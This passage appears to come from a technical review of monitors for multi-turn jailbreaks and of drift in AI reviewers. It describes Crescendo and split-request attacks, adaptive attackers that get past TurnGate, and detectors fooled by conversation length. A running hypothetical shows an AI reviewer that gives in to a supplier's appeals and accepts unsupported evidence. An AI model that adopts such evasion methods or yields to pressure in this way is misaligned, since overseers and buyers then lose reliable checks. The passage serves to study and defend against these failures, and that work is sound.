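Without the labels for individual turns, the same base model blocked many more harmless conversations and usually intervened too early. Reinforcement learning then halved the misses, but nearly two-thirds of that improvement came from blocking earlier than necessary and about a third from blocking at the right turn.

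GPT-5.2 blocked fewer harmless conversations with access to the replies than without it, but missed nearly twice as many harmful ones. The two set-ups also used different instructions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the replies. The cleanest test of the paper's central idea would have been a version of TurnGate trained on user messages alone, but the main comparison does not include one.

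TurnGate's false refusal rate, one harmless conversation in six, is probably a better guide to what a buyer would face than DeepContext's false alarm rate of 3.5%. TurnGate's harmless test conversations resembled the attacks in topic and vocabulary, while DeepContext's were ordinary chats and routine instructions. A buyer's conversations would be more like TurnGate's, since honest and dishonest suppliers discuss the same subjects in the same polite tone. Each false refusal would also be more disruptive than an extra warning, because in the tests a block ended the conversation.

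TurnGate was also weaker against persistent attackers. When an automated attacker could see which replies TurnGate let through and adapt, it succeeded on 26% of goals after one round of five attempts and on just under 68% after five rounds. A supplier allowed to resubmit a section without limit has a similar advantage.

### Whether an internal warning sign survives a conversation

Another family of detectors looks inside the model that receives the messages. GradSafe, designed for single prompts, pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The score is the cosine similarity between the new gradient and a reference direction averaged over known unsafe prompts:

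$$S(x) = \cos\bigl(\nabla L(x),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr)$$

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applies GradSafe to conversations. The method slides a window over the user's messages, scores each window and keeps the highest score. A window of one message makes it a single-message scanner, while larger windows include more of the history in each score.

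They used 537 jailbreaks written by people and two sets of harmless conversations. One set had 183 short, tidy chats generated by a language model. The other had 2,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection, chosen to match the jailbreaks in length. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random jailbreak scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

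With a window of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against the generated chats and 0.76 against the real ones. The alarm threshold transferred even worse, wrongly flagging 8.7% of generated chats but 90.9% of real ones. Real users write about sensitive topics, role-play and sometimes paste in text that looks like an attack. An operator who tuned a detector on invented honest suppliers could have the same problem with real ones.

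More history also made this detector worse. Its AUC against the real conversations was 0.81 with one message at a time, 0.76 with three and 0.74 with the full history. The drop was larger in conversations with at least seven user messages, from 0.86 with single messages to 0.74 with the full history. Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to harmless text pulling the gradient away from the unsafe direction. That explanation may apply only to the Llama model they used, because on a Qwen model the full history worked best, although the AUC was only 0.59.

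The detector failed on Crescendo, an automated attack that begins with harmless questions and builds on the chatbot's answers. On 149 successful attacks, the AUC was 0.50 with single messages and about 0.31 with windows of three. The lower value means the detector usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats. As in the supplier's exchange, the attacker's messages were formal and neutral, and the harmful content appeared in the replies. The detector's input did not include those replies.

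A longer history can also help a detector. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that its detector, JDPI, improved when it read all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest. Accuracy rose from 77% to 89%, and false alarms fell from 51% to 22%. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a test of only 224 conversations, 82 of them harmless. Flagging 22% of harmless conversations would still be too many for most reviews. The two studies show that the effect of adding history depends on the method and the model, so operators need to test it.

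### How the number of turns can inflate results

A detector can score well on a test without having learned anything about what people said. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treated each conversation as a path through a space of meanings, with one point per message, and used features such as the path's length and directness to predict which of 7,525 Crescendo attacks would succeed. All the conversations were attacks, so the task was easier to define than telling attackers from honest users, but less useful to an operator who wants to tell them apart.

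The first AUC was 0.991 because of a confound, a factor tied to the outcome that can be mistaken for the effect under study. Here the confound was the number of turns. The attack software stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and gave up after eight. Every failed attack therefore lasted exactly eight turns, so a program could identify most outcomes just by counting turns.

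Removing the turn count from the features left the AUC at 0.991, because a path with more points is longer, so path length still reflected the number of turns. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Some signal remained after two turns, with an AUC of about 0.61, while Llama Guard 4 was near 0.5.

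The researchers estimate that length accounted for about 95% of the original signal. They convert each AUC $A$ into a distance between successful and failed attacks, $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution. If the features are normally distributed, and length and shape are independent, the squared distances add up:

$$3.35^2 \approx 3.27^2 + 0.74^2$$

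The left side comes from the full data, 0.74 comes from the six-turn comparison, and 3.27 is the remainder attributed to length. But the comparison also changed the mix of attacks. Judging from the published percentages, it kept nearly all of the failed attacks but only about 640 of roughly 5,200 successful ones, because most successes had ended sooner. If those quick successes had the most distinctive paths, leaving them out lowered the AUC for a reason other than length, and the 95% figure is too high.

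The same problem could affect DeepContext's results, in the opposite direction. Its test jailbreaks had a median of seven turns and its harmless conversations a median of four. A rule that flagged every conversation of seven turns or more would catch at least half of the jailbreaks without reading the text. A recurrent memory can easily learn to track how long a conversation has lasted, and Albrethsen and colleagues do not report results on conversations of equal length. DeepContext's result on single requests shows that it can also recognise content, but the published figures don't show how much, if at all, length contributed to its results.

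Whether a long conversation looks safe or dangerous depends on how the researchers collected the data. In *PsychoPass* the long conversations were failed attacks, and in the DeepContext test they were more often attacks than harmless chats. A buyer who trained a detector on reviews would need honest and weak documents with the same number of sections. Otherwise the detector might learn to flag suppliers for writing a lot.

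### From harmful requests to lenient reviews

The studies of DeepContext, hierarchical attention, TurnGate, gradients and conversation paths all tested attempts to obtain harmful content. None tested an AI reviewer whose standards had slipped. This difference affects which answer counts as correct. Hu and colleagues label a conversation a jailbreak if manipulation leads the chatbot to produce harmful content. A reviewer that says it accepts the supplier's word on staff attendance has produced no harmful content, so by that definition a detector would be right to classify the exchange as safe.

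Even a smaller change of subject seems to make a detector less accurate. When TurnGate was trained only on chemistry, it missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity. When it was trained only on cybersecurity, it missed 41% of harmful chemistry conversations instead of 12%, and its false refusals rose from 2.6% to 26.1%. Moving to reviews would be a larger change, because the detector would have to look for missing evidence rather than the dangerous information it looked for in both subjects.

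Detectors trained on jailbreaks might also recognise a reviewer that concedes, if they learn conversational patterns independently of content. Some jailbreaks resemble the supplier's appeals in structure, with small requests, references to earlier answers and new attempts after a refusal. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on thousands of conversations in which each request builds on the compliance gained before. In *PsychoPass*, one of the more common surviving features was a long, steady decline along one dimension of the path, which Ozmen and Majumdar interpret as the model gradually conceding. But they did not test that interpretation, and the important features differed between the two ways of encoding the text.

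A detector trained on cybersecurity attacks might also flag the supplier's exchange merely for its vocabulary, since the sections discuss access to data and responses to break-ins. The buyer could check for this by having a lenient reviewer and a strict one answer the same supplier messages. A useful detector would score the lenient reviewer's exchange much higher. GradSafe, as Sheta and colleagues applied it, could not distinguish the two exchanges. TurnGate's input would include the difference, but TurnGate has not been trained to reflect it in its score.

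Retraining is possible, and TurnGate's labelling method is a reasonable one to follow. Someone would have to mark the first point in each review where the reviewer accepted something the evidence didn't support, and pair that review with a sound one on the same subject. The detector would also need the written standards as input. The buyer would then have to test it on standards it had not seen in training, because a detector that had only learned to look for the words "auditor's report" would fail when a different buyer asked for something else.

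## Explicit records and rules that track the state of a conversation

The detectors trained so far had no lenient reviews to learn from. An operator can instead write an explicit rule and check it at every turn by tracking the state of the conversation. The record can hold more than the single number tracked by a cumulative sum, such as what the model has disclosed, what it has refused or what evidence it has accepted.

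### Three signals and one score

The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, which Mishra and colleagues published in July 2026, computes three signals after each turn:

- Semantic drift, $S_1$, is the distance, from 0 to 2, between the session's declared purpose and the conversation so far.
- Accumulated disclosures, $S_2$, measures how complete a profile the model's replies have given of each person, organisation or place. It runs from 0 to 1.
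- Softening refusals, $S_3$, is the compliance gradient, which is positive when refusals become rarer.

The second signal is computed from a set of records. A person's record has six fields, such as employer, location and contact details, and each field has a weight between 0.05 (public) and 0.35 (restricted). The program adds up the weights of the disclosed fields, multiplies the sum by the square of the share of fields disclosed, and divides by the total weight of all six fields. If every field has a weight of 0.10, the signal is $0.30 \times 0.5^2 / 0.60 = 0.125$ after three disclosures and 1 after all six. Because the share is squared, the last few disclosures raise the signal much more than the first few.

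With the default weights, the combined score is

$$CRA(t) = 0.35\,\frac{S_1(t)}{2} + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\sigma\bigl(\kappa S_3(t)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the third signal into the range from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly it reacts. The default warning level is 0.45.

The supplier's review would barely raise the score. The reviewer discloses almost nothing about anyone, so $S_2$ stays near 0. It also accepts every section, so its rejection rate never falls, which keeps $S_3$ at 0 and the third term at 0.10. The score could then reach 0.45 only if the conversation had come to mean the exact opposite of its declared purpose.

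Temporal Context Awareness, an earlier system that Kulkarni and Namer published in March 2025, also follows the whole conversation. Guida and colleagues describe it as giving the conversation so far a new risk score at each turn. The three signals add a breakdown of the score, so an operator who receives an alarm can see whether drift, disclosures or softening refusals caused it.

### The delay before an alarm

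Mishra and colleagues give a lower bound on how quickly the third signal can react. If $L$ is the number of turns between the first softening and the alarm, and $w$ is the number of recent turns in the window, then

$$L \ge w$$

The default window is six turns. If the supplier's reviewer began to soften at section 2, the earliest alarm would come at section 8, after the review had ended. This is only the minimum delay, and an alarm may never come.

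The bound also doesn't hold for every decline. If a model refuses consistently and then suddenly stops, the slope over a six-reply window turns negative with the first compliant reply, is steepest after the third, and returns to zero after the sixth, when the window contains no refusals. A detector with a low enough threshold would therefore catch this collapse well before six turns, and one that waited for six would miss it. The bound applies to a detector that waits until its window contains only replies from after the decline began, which makes more sense for a slow decline.

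The signal's sign is also worth checking before implementation, because the paper defines 1 as a compliant reply but then calls the same variable a refusal indicator. A decline in refusals gives a positive signal only if 1 marks a refusal.

### How the score performed

To test the framework, Mishra and colleagues used templates to generate 1,200 conversations, each with eight user turns. Half contained one of three types of attack: a harmful request split into parts, steady pressure on the model to comply, or the piecemeal collection of facts about a person. The other half were harmless conversations on the same topics.

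On the 240 test conversations, the combined score had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A threshold that caught 90% of attacks also flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. The score worked almost perfectly on split requests and pressure, but its AUC on fact collection was only 0.16. The harmless conversations there were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognisable names than the attacks, so the program recorded more disclosures in them. GPT-4o mini separated attacks from harmless conversations perfectly when it read the full transcripts, so information was lost when the conversations were reduced to signals.

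The team also trained a small network with a learned memory to read the signals. Its AUC was 0.99 but dropped to 0.83 when a language model reworded the templates. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.92 on both sets.

When Mishra and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data, the original network still recognised pressure perfectly. It did slightly worse than chance on split requests (0.45), and on fact collection it ranked every harmless conversation above every attack. They therefore do not claim that the network works on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

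On 750 attacks written by people, the network ranked conversations well (AUC 0.92), but it caught only 21% of the attacks with a threshold chosen on generated conversations. Good ranking is of limited use to an operator who has no labelled conversations of their own to set the threshold.

The false alarm figures are hard to rely on. For one version of the network, the false alarm rate on ordinary chats is zero in the text and 60% in the accompanying table. For the recommended setting, the paper reports that raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut false alarms on 1,000 ordinary chats from 100% to zero and raised the share of attacks caught from 90% to 100%. A higher threshold cannot catch more attacks in the same conversations, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or come from different data. Even if the false alarm rates are right, a detector this sensitive to small changes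 in its threshold would be difficult to use.

### A rule about the order of events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines forbidden sequences of events and uses a program to check whether one has occurred, rather than combining signals into a score.

Such rules use temporal logic, a notation for statements about order. The program first reduces each turn to a list of facts that are true or false. Let $p$ mean "the user states a harmful aim" and $q$ mean "the user asks the model to continue, and the reply gives detailed help". Two operators are enough to connect them. $\mathbf{X}q$ means that $q$ is true at the next turn, and $\mathbf{F}p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later turn. The rule

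$$\mathbf{F}(p \wedge \mathbf{X}q)$$

therefore describes a conversation in which, at some point, a user states a harmful aim and gets detailed help with it in the next turn.

To check the rule, the program only has to remember which of three states it is in.

| Turn | $p$ | $q$ | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | Searching |
| 2 | true | false | Waiting for $q$ |
| 3 | false | false | Searching |
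| 4 | true | false | Waiting for $q$ |
| 5 | false | true | Violation |

At turn 3 the model refused, so the program went back to searching. If the user had stated the aim only at turn 2, the help at turn 5 would not have matched, because $\mathbf{X}$ covers only the next turn. SpecGuard handles longer gaps with facts about the conversation history, such as "an earlier turn established the aim that the user now refers to".

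SpecGuard has ten rules, four about a single turn and six about two consecutive turns. Each rule triggers an alarm only if the model has given substantive help, so a user's messages alone can never trigger one. A system built this way could therefore distinguish a lenient reviewer from a strict one. In live use, SpecGuard also checks each draft reply before it is sent, as TurnGate does.

### From messages to facts

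The rules are exact, but the messages they apply to are ordinary language. SpecGuard converts messages into facts in four steps:

1. Fifty-two text matchers search the message and the reply for words, phrases and structures, such as numbered steps or quantities with units. Each records where it found a match.
2. Six further matchers connect pieces of evidence, for instance by linking "continue" to an aim the user stated earlier.
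3. A set of conditions filters out misleading matches, such as negated statements, isolated keywords and replies that refuse.
4. The remaining evidence switches on some of 15 facts: two about the history, six about the user's message and seven about the reply.

None of the 15 facts means "attack" or "unsafe reply". Otherwise the rules would only repeat a judgment that the matchers had already made.

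Li and colleagues prove that the program raises an alarm exactly when the listed facts satisfy a rule. The proof doesn't cover how messages are converted into those facts. If a matcher misses a reworded request or mistakes a safety warning for instructions, the program will apply its rules correctly to an inaccurate record. The paper gives no separate accuracy figure for the conversion. Li and colleagues replayed 1,652 recorded explanations for alarms on random lists of facts, and all reproduced the alarm. This confirms that the explanations match the decisions, but the test used no real messages, so it cannot show whether the program converts messages into facts correctly.

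### What SpecGuard caught

The team tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three benchmark sets, using the same rules for all three. They compared it with four guard models, which judged each turn separately and flagged a conversation if they flagged any of its turns.

| Benchmark | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1, all ten rules | F1, single-turn rules only | F1, best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
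| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.899 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.717 |

The third and fourth numerical columns are based on the same facts, so the difference between them shows the effect of the two-turn rules. On SafeMTData, those rules caught 184 more attacks and added only five false alarms. On the Chinese set, they caught 25 more attacks and added one false alarm. Rules about order clearly help, but SpecGuard had most of its lead over the guard models without them. Memory may have contributed more than this comparison shows, because one of the single-turn rules also uses a fact about the earlier conversation.

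The guard models processed only one turn at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how SpecGuard would rank against detectors that process the whole conversation. SpecGuard's results are also surprisingly good for a system based on text patterns. Its patterns are more elaborate than Corll's, which missed attacks in innocuous language, but the results would be more convincing if another team reproduced them with newly worded attacks.

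### A separate check for escalation

The Cognitive Firewall, which Guida and colleagues published in July 2026, uses one of its four checks, the consistency gate, to look for escalation. Before the chatbot replies, a small language model checks the transcript for gradual escalation, drift from a harmless opening, contradictions with earlier statements, and a harmful task split across turns. It outputs "consistent" or "escalating" with a one-sentence reason. The gate is inactive on the first turn because there are no earlier turns to compare.

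The gate keeps no compact record because it rereads the conversation each time, but it applies an explicit written rule. It was the first check to fire in 48 of the 50 gradual escalation attacks. The table shows what happened when the team switched it off.

| Attack | Blocked before harm, with the gate | Without it | Harmful answer obtained, with the gate | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 100% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
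| Request split into harmless parts | 78% | 64% | 2% | 4% |
| Written by human testers | 86% | 72% | 14% | 16% |

Without the gate, the firewall blocked far fewer attacks, but the number that succeeded barely rose. Other checks, including the one that inspects the chatbot's answer, caught some attacks, and some would have failed even with no defence. The gate therefore mainly stopped conversations earlier, which could matter more in a review, where later verdicts can build on an early concession.

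In the same tests, Guida and colleagues' reconstruction of Temporal Context Awareness blocked only 16% of the gradual escalation attacks. This is consistent with a specific question working better than a general risk score, but the reconstruction may not perform like the original, and the firewall also had three other checks.

A consistency gate could also miss the error in the supplier's case. When the reviewer accepts the supplier's word on software updates because it did so on staff training, its verdicts are consistent with each other but conflict with the written standards, which the gate does not receive. A check for reviewers would have to compare each verdict with those standards first, then with the earlier verdicts.

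### An evidence ledger for the supplier's review

The following ledger illustrates how a buyer could do that, though none of the three studies tested anything like it. The ledger has one line for each criterion and ranks evidence as 3 for an outside auditor's document, 2 for the supplier's record of its own test, and 1 for the supplier's word. The buyer fills in the "demanded" column before the review begins, and the reviewer cannot change it.

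The reviewer may loosen a criterion only if it cites new evidence showing why less is enough in this case. For backups, that evidence could be a page in the auditor's report on section 1 that also covers a trial restoration. An earlier verdict doesn't count, and neither does the weaker document the reviewer is about to accept.

| Section | Demanded | Accepted | Reason recorded for accepting less | Check against the standards | Check against the previous section |
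|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | 3 | 3 | Not needed | Silent | Silent |
| 2. Training | 3 | 1 | None | Fires | Fires |
| 3. Backups | 3 | 2 | Verdict on section 2 | Fires | Silent |
| 4. Updates | 3 | 1 | Verdicts on sections 2 and 3 | Fires | Fires |
| 5. Break-ins | 3 | 1 | Earlier verdicts | Fires | Silent |
| 6. Subcontractors | 3 | 1 | Earlier verdicts | Fires | Silent |

The rule first triggers at section 2, before the supplier has appealed to consistency, so the buyer could still withhold the verdict.

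The last column shows the effect of a tempting mistake, which is to compare each section only with the one before it. A ledger built this way also flags section 2, but the supplier's word then becomes its baseline. It does not flag section 6, where the stakes are highest, because the reviewer accepted equally weak evidence in section 5.

For this document, the check against the standards needs no memory of earlier turns. A memory becomes necessary when the supplier contests a verdict. Suppose the reviewer rejects section 3, the supplier objects without sending anything, and the reviewer gives in. In SpecGuard's notation, the forbidden sequence for that criterion is

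$$\mathbf{F}\bigl(\text{rejected} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{accepted} \wedge \neg\,\text{new evidence})\bigr)$$

where $\neg$ means "no". If the supplier spent a turn on another subject before it objected, this rule would miss the reversal, so the ledger should instead remember that section 3 stands rejected until a document changes that. For a vague standard such as "adequate testing", the ledger can also record what the reviewer first accepted as adequate, for comparison with later sections.

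### A persuadable bookkeeper

Persuasion can still influence a model that fills in the "accepted" column, even though it has no effect on the program that compares the columns. The model might record the supplier's summary of its own backup trial as an independent test because the supplier describes it that way. Guida and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their firewall. Its checking model reads text that the attacker controls, and because the same model runs all four checks, one successful manipulation could disable them all, though the researchers did not test this.

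The buyer can reduce the risk by relying less on the model's judgment. The model could copy out the document's title, its issuer and the relevant sentence instead of rating the evidence. An ordinary program would then check that the sentence appears in the file and that the issuer is on the buyer's list of auditors. SpecGuard similarly rejects any alarm whose evidence it cannot reproduce from its records.

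The buyer could also follow SpecGuard more closely by using only text patterns. Arguments wouldn't affect the patterns, but the supplier could still get past them with unexpected wording. Neither arrangement would detect a forged auditor's report, so someone would still have to confirm important documents with the auditor.

### Faults that no rule describes

A rule detects only the patterns its writer anticipated. Mishra and colleagues added two new types of attack to their benchmark, one based on role-play and one that hid a request among long harmless messages. The combined score tended to rank these attacks below the harmless conversations, with AUCs of 0.27 and 0.26.

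The ledger has the same limitation. An auditor's report would count as a 3 even if it were five years old or covered a different product. The buyer can add columns for date and scope, but only after thinking of them. A supplier who knows the rule could also attach a new but irrelevant document to every objection, giving the reviewer something new to cite each time. Someone would then have to judge whether the document bears on the criterion, which is the kind of judgment the ledger was meant to limit.

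According to Li and colleagues, rules that are too broad penalise harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, while rules that are too narrow catch only a few fixed phrasings. A buyer can manage this trade-off by keeping the ledger's rule narrow, having a person read a sample of the reviews that passed, and adding a column whenever the reader finds a new kind of fault.

### Honest clarifications

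A ledger that counts only new files as new evidence would raise a false alarm when an honest supplier points to a certificate the reviewer overlooked. The ledger should also record which pages the reviewer has cited, so that an overlooked page counts as new evidence.

Other clarifications concern the standards themselves. If the supplier explains that it has no subcontractors, section 6 doesn't apply, and no auditor's report could exist. The reviewer should not decide this alone, because a supplier with something to hide could also claim that a criterion doesn't apply to it. The buyer could confirm the exception and record it in the "demanded" column.

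Nobody knows how often such a ledger would raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of sound sections, and its errors were independent, about 11% of honest six-section reviews would contain at least one false alarm. That might be acceptable if an alarm only requires a person to look at one line and the document it cites.

An alarm in a review should also be reversible. In SpecGuard a violation is permanent, which makes sense for harmful instructions because no later message can take them back. But a supplier can still send a missing auditor's report. The ledger could mark section 2 as open when the rule fires and close it when the report arrives. The buyer would sign only when no line was open.

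## Reviewing again without the conversation

The buyer can also check a verdict by having the section reviewed again without the conversation. If the reviewer accepts the section only when it can see the conversation, something in the conversation probably affected the verdict.

### The same argument in two settings

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model treats an argument differently when a user presents it as an objection. They had several models answer 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets, on subjects from everyday knowledge to medicine, and write out their reasoning. When two models disagreed, one model's reasoning became the challenge to the other's answer. This gave about 3,570 pairs for eight models, and roughly half of the first answers were right.

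In one setting, the model answered and the user sent the challenge as the next message. In the other, the model saw both answers in a new prompt, labelled only as the first and second response, and had to say which was correct. The table shows how often each model switched from its first answer to the challenger's.

| Model | All answers: user's reply | All answers: side by side | Right answers: user's reply | Right answers: side by side |
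|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
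| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

The challenge contained the same reasoning in both settings, so its content can't explain the average gap of 12.5 points. But some of the gap may come from the chance to reason first, because the side-by-side prompt instructed the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before concluding, while the user's message requested only a letter.

GPT-4o mini showed the opposite effect. Kumaran and colleagues found two tendencies, sticking to a visible answer and overreacting to disagreement. A side-by-side comparison may weaken both, so the net effect could differ between models.

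The models also gave up more answers when the user's message included some reasoning. They gave up 43.3% when it contained half of the reasoning and 24.1% when it contained only the rival answer. Yet when the user stated the rival answer casually and confidently, also without reasons, they gave up 84.5%. Tone may not fully explain the difference between the two messages without reasons, because only the formal one reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis.

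Side-by-side judging also made the models less likely to accept a correct challenge. They did so 55.7% of the time, compared with 66.4% in conversation. At the average rates, side-by-side judging still gives better final accuracy whenever more than about 43% of the first answers were right. If 80% of a reviewer's verdicts were right and someone challenged all of them, accuracy would fall by about 23 points in conversation and 14 points side by side. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact numbers will differ for newer ones.

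Kim and Khashabi suggest that users who want to correct a model should start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation task.

### A second look in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested review in fresh sessions on longer material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song had 150 errors planted in them. The same model then reviewed the pieces for errors, working either in the session that had produced the text or in a new one.

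Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%. A second review in the original session, with the first review still visible, scored 21.7%, a statistically significant difference. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is too close to the fresh-session score to show which is better. So a second review seems to work better without the conversation, but the study doesn't establish that a fresh-session review is better than the first review.

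The evidence is fairly weak. The fresh session's score ranged from 23.7% to 37.2% over three runs, and its reviews were in English while those in the original session were in Korean. Song also excluded one run of single reviews because its records might not be genuine model output. With that run included, the fresh session would have scored significantly higher than the single review.

### Measuring drift as a gap

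To turn the comparison into a check on drift, the buyer could do the following for each section:

1. Restore the conversation to the point just before the verdict and have the reviewer decide ten times from there.
2. Give the standards, the whole document and its evidence to the same model in ten new conversations, and ask for a verdict on that section.
3. Subtract the second acceptance rate from the first.

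The new conversations should leave out earlier verdicts and the supplier's appeals to them. They should also leave out old scores, which Kapetanovic and colleagues found can influence a new verdict. The measure is then

$$G = p_{\text{history}} - p_{\text{fresh}}$$

The results for the supplier's document might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Section | Accepted with history | Accepted without it | Gap |
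|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 2. Training | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 |
| 3. Backups | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 |
| 4. Updates | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 |
| 5. Break-ins | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 |
| 6. Subcontractors | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 |

Whether a gap is meaningful depends on how much verdicts ordinarily vary. The judges in *Jagged Judges* changed 2–9% of their verdicts on average without any reason to, but verdicts on borderline sections vary more. The worst case is a section that the model accepts half of the time with or without the history. Even then, the runs with history would have at least five more acceptances than the runs without it only about 2% of the time, and at least three more about 13% of the time. A threshold of five is therefore reasonable, and sections 3 to 6 all exceed it. If all six sections were that borderline, the chance of at least one false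 alarm would be about 12%.

Section 2 doesn't trigger the alarm, although accepting it was the reviewer's first mistake. The supplier had not yet made any appeal, so little in the history could change the verdict. The runs still split evenly, which is a good reason for a person to read that section.

A large gap shows that the conversation changed the verdict, but someone still has to check the evidence to learn which verdict is right.

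### Extra runs and lost clarifications

The full check takes 120 runs for a document that originally needed six. The buyer could avoid most of them by doing three fresh runs for each accepted section first, and the other 17 only if at least one of the three rejects it. A section that fresh reviews accept 20% of the time would pass all three only about 0.8% of the time. A sound section that they accept 95% of the time would trigger the full check about 14% of the time, so a sound six-section document would need about 33 extra runs on average.

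Reviewing again without the conversation also discards legitimate clarifications. Suppose the supplier explained during the discussion of section 2 that the "verification team" named in its backup report belongs to an outside audit firm. The original reviewer would be right to accept section 3, but fresh copies would reject it, and the difference would look like drift.

A third set of runs can separate the two. In these, the reviewer receives the document and a list of confirmed facts from the conversation, but no verdicts or arguments. If $p_{\text{facts}}$ is the acceptance rate in those runs,

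$$G = (p_{\text{history}} - p_{\text{facts}}) + (p_{\text{facts}} - p_{\text{fresh}})$$

Suppose the facts raised acceptances for section 3 from two in ten to seven. Clarifications would then account for five of the six points in the gap, and the rest of the conversation for one. If the facts raised acceptances only to three, clarifications would account for one point and the rest of the conversation for five. A person would have to compile the list of facts, because a model that has drifted might record the supplier's claims as facts. Even then, the fresh reviewer might give a sound clarification too little weight, as the side-by-side judges did with correct challenges.

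### Reminders during the conversation

An operator could instead keep the conversation and try to prevent drift with periodic grounding, bringing the model back to the evidence or its instructions at intervals. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this on a chatbot in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. This is the same pilot of 27 twelve-turn conversations on unsupported premises; the International Conference on Machine Learning lists it under two titles.

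Each of its nine personas had three conversations, one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction about the chatbot's role, and one with neither. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 then scored from −1 to 4 how far the chatbot had endorsed the persona's unsupported beliefs. Scores were 0.55 points lower with periodic grounding than with neither intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73, $p = 0.0078$).

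That $p$-value is how often a difference this large would arise if each persona's result were equally likely to go either way. Nine personas allow only $2^9 = 512$ patterns of signs, and 0.0078 is 4 in 512. That implies that eight personas scored lower with grounding, while the ninth was unchanged or moved slightly the other way. The result is consistent across personas, but each combination of persona and policy had only one conversation, so nobody knows how much a repeat would vary.

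The pilot provides no evidence that repetition caused the improvement. Grounding and the single instruction differed by 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 in favour of grounding to 0.18 against it. Based on that interval's width, a study would need about 66 personas for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points.

The scoring was also not fully blind. The team removed the intervention prompts from the transcripts, but a program could still identify the policy from the chatbot's style in 15 of the 27 conversations, compared with 9 expected from guessing. The scoring models might have been influenced by the same stylistic differences. The pilot measured agreement with users' beliefs, which is only loosely related to how a reviewer applies an audit requirement.

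The wording of a reminder may matter more than its frequency. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to follow a safety rule stated earlier in a long history. GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely when the rule was stated explicitly, but the rate was 12.4 points lower when it had to find the rule in the history. Methods that supplied the correct rule directly helped much more than a prompt reminder, which helped only a little. For section 3, the buyer should therefore repeat the requirement itself, a trial restoration by an outside auditor, instead of telling the reviewer to remember its standards.

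### Writing out the standards first

A judge's criteria can shift even without a conversation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, judging every pair in both orders. They counted how often the order changed the verdict, and how many verdicts would have to change for the six answers to form a consistent ranking.

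When the answers were close in quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge, but its verdicts under the two answer orders still conflicted on 25% of pairs, compared with 44% for GPT-5. Human verdicts conflicted on 33%, but a different person judged each order, so that figure includes disagreement between people.

Feng and colleagues suspected that the models were judging different pairs of answers to the same question by different criteria, a problem they call "situational preference". To test this, they had a model write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. Conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and contradictions in the ranking by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge with conflicts on 40% of pairs would still have them on about 34%.

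The supplier's reviewer has written standards, but a phrase such as "adequate testing" is open to interpretation. Before a model reads any of the supplier's text, the buyer could have it write down what would count as adequate, and have a person approve the result. Both the original reviewer and the fresh copies should receive that interpretation. Otherwise each copy might interpret the phrase differently, which would add to the ordinary variation and make drift harder to detect. Fixed criteria can still be wrong, and a reviewer would then apply the same mistake consistently.

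### A document that misleads on first reading

History-free review cannot detect a document that misleads a reviewer on first reading. Suppose the backup report comes from an "independent testing company" that the supplier secretly owns. The original reviewer and all ten fresh copies would probably accept it, so the gap between them would be zero.

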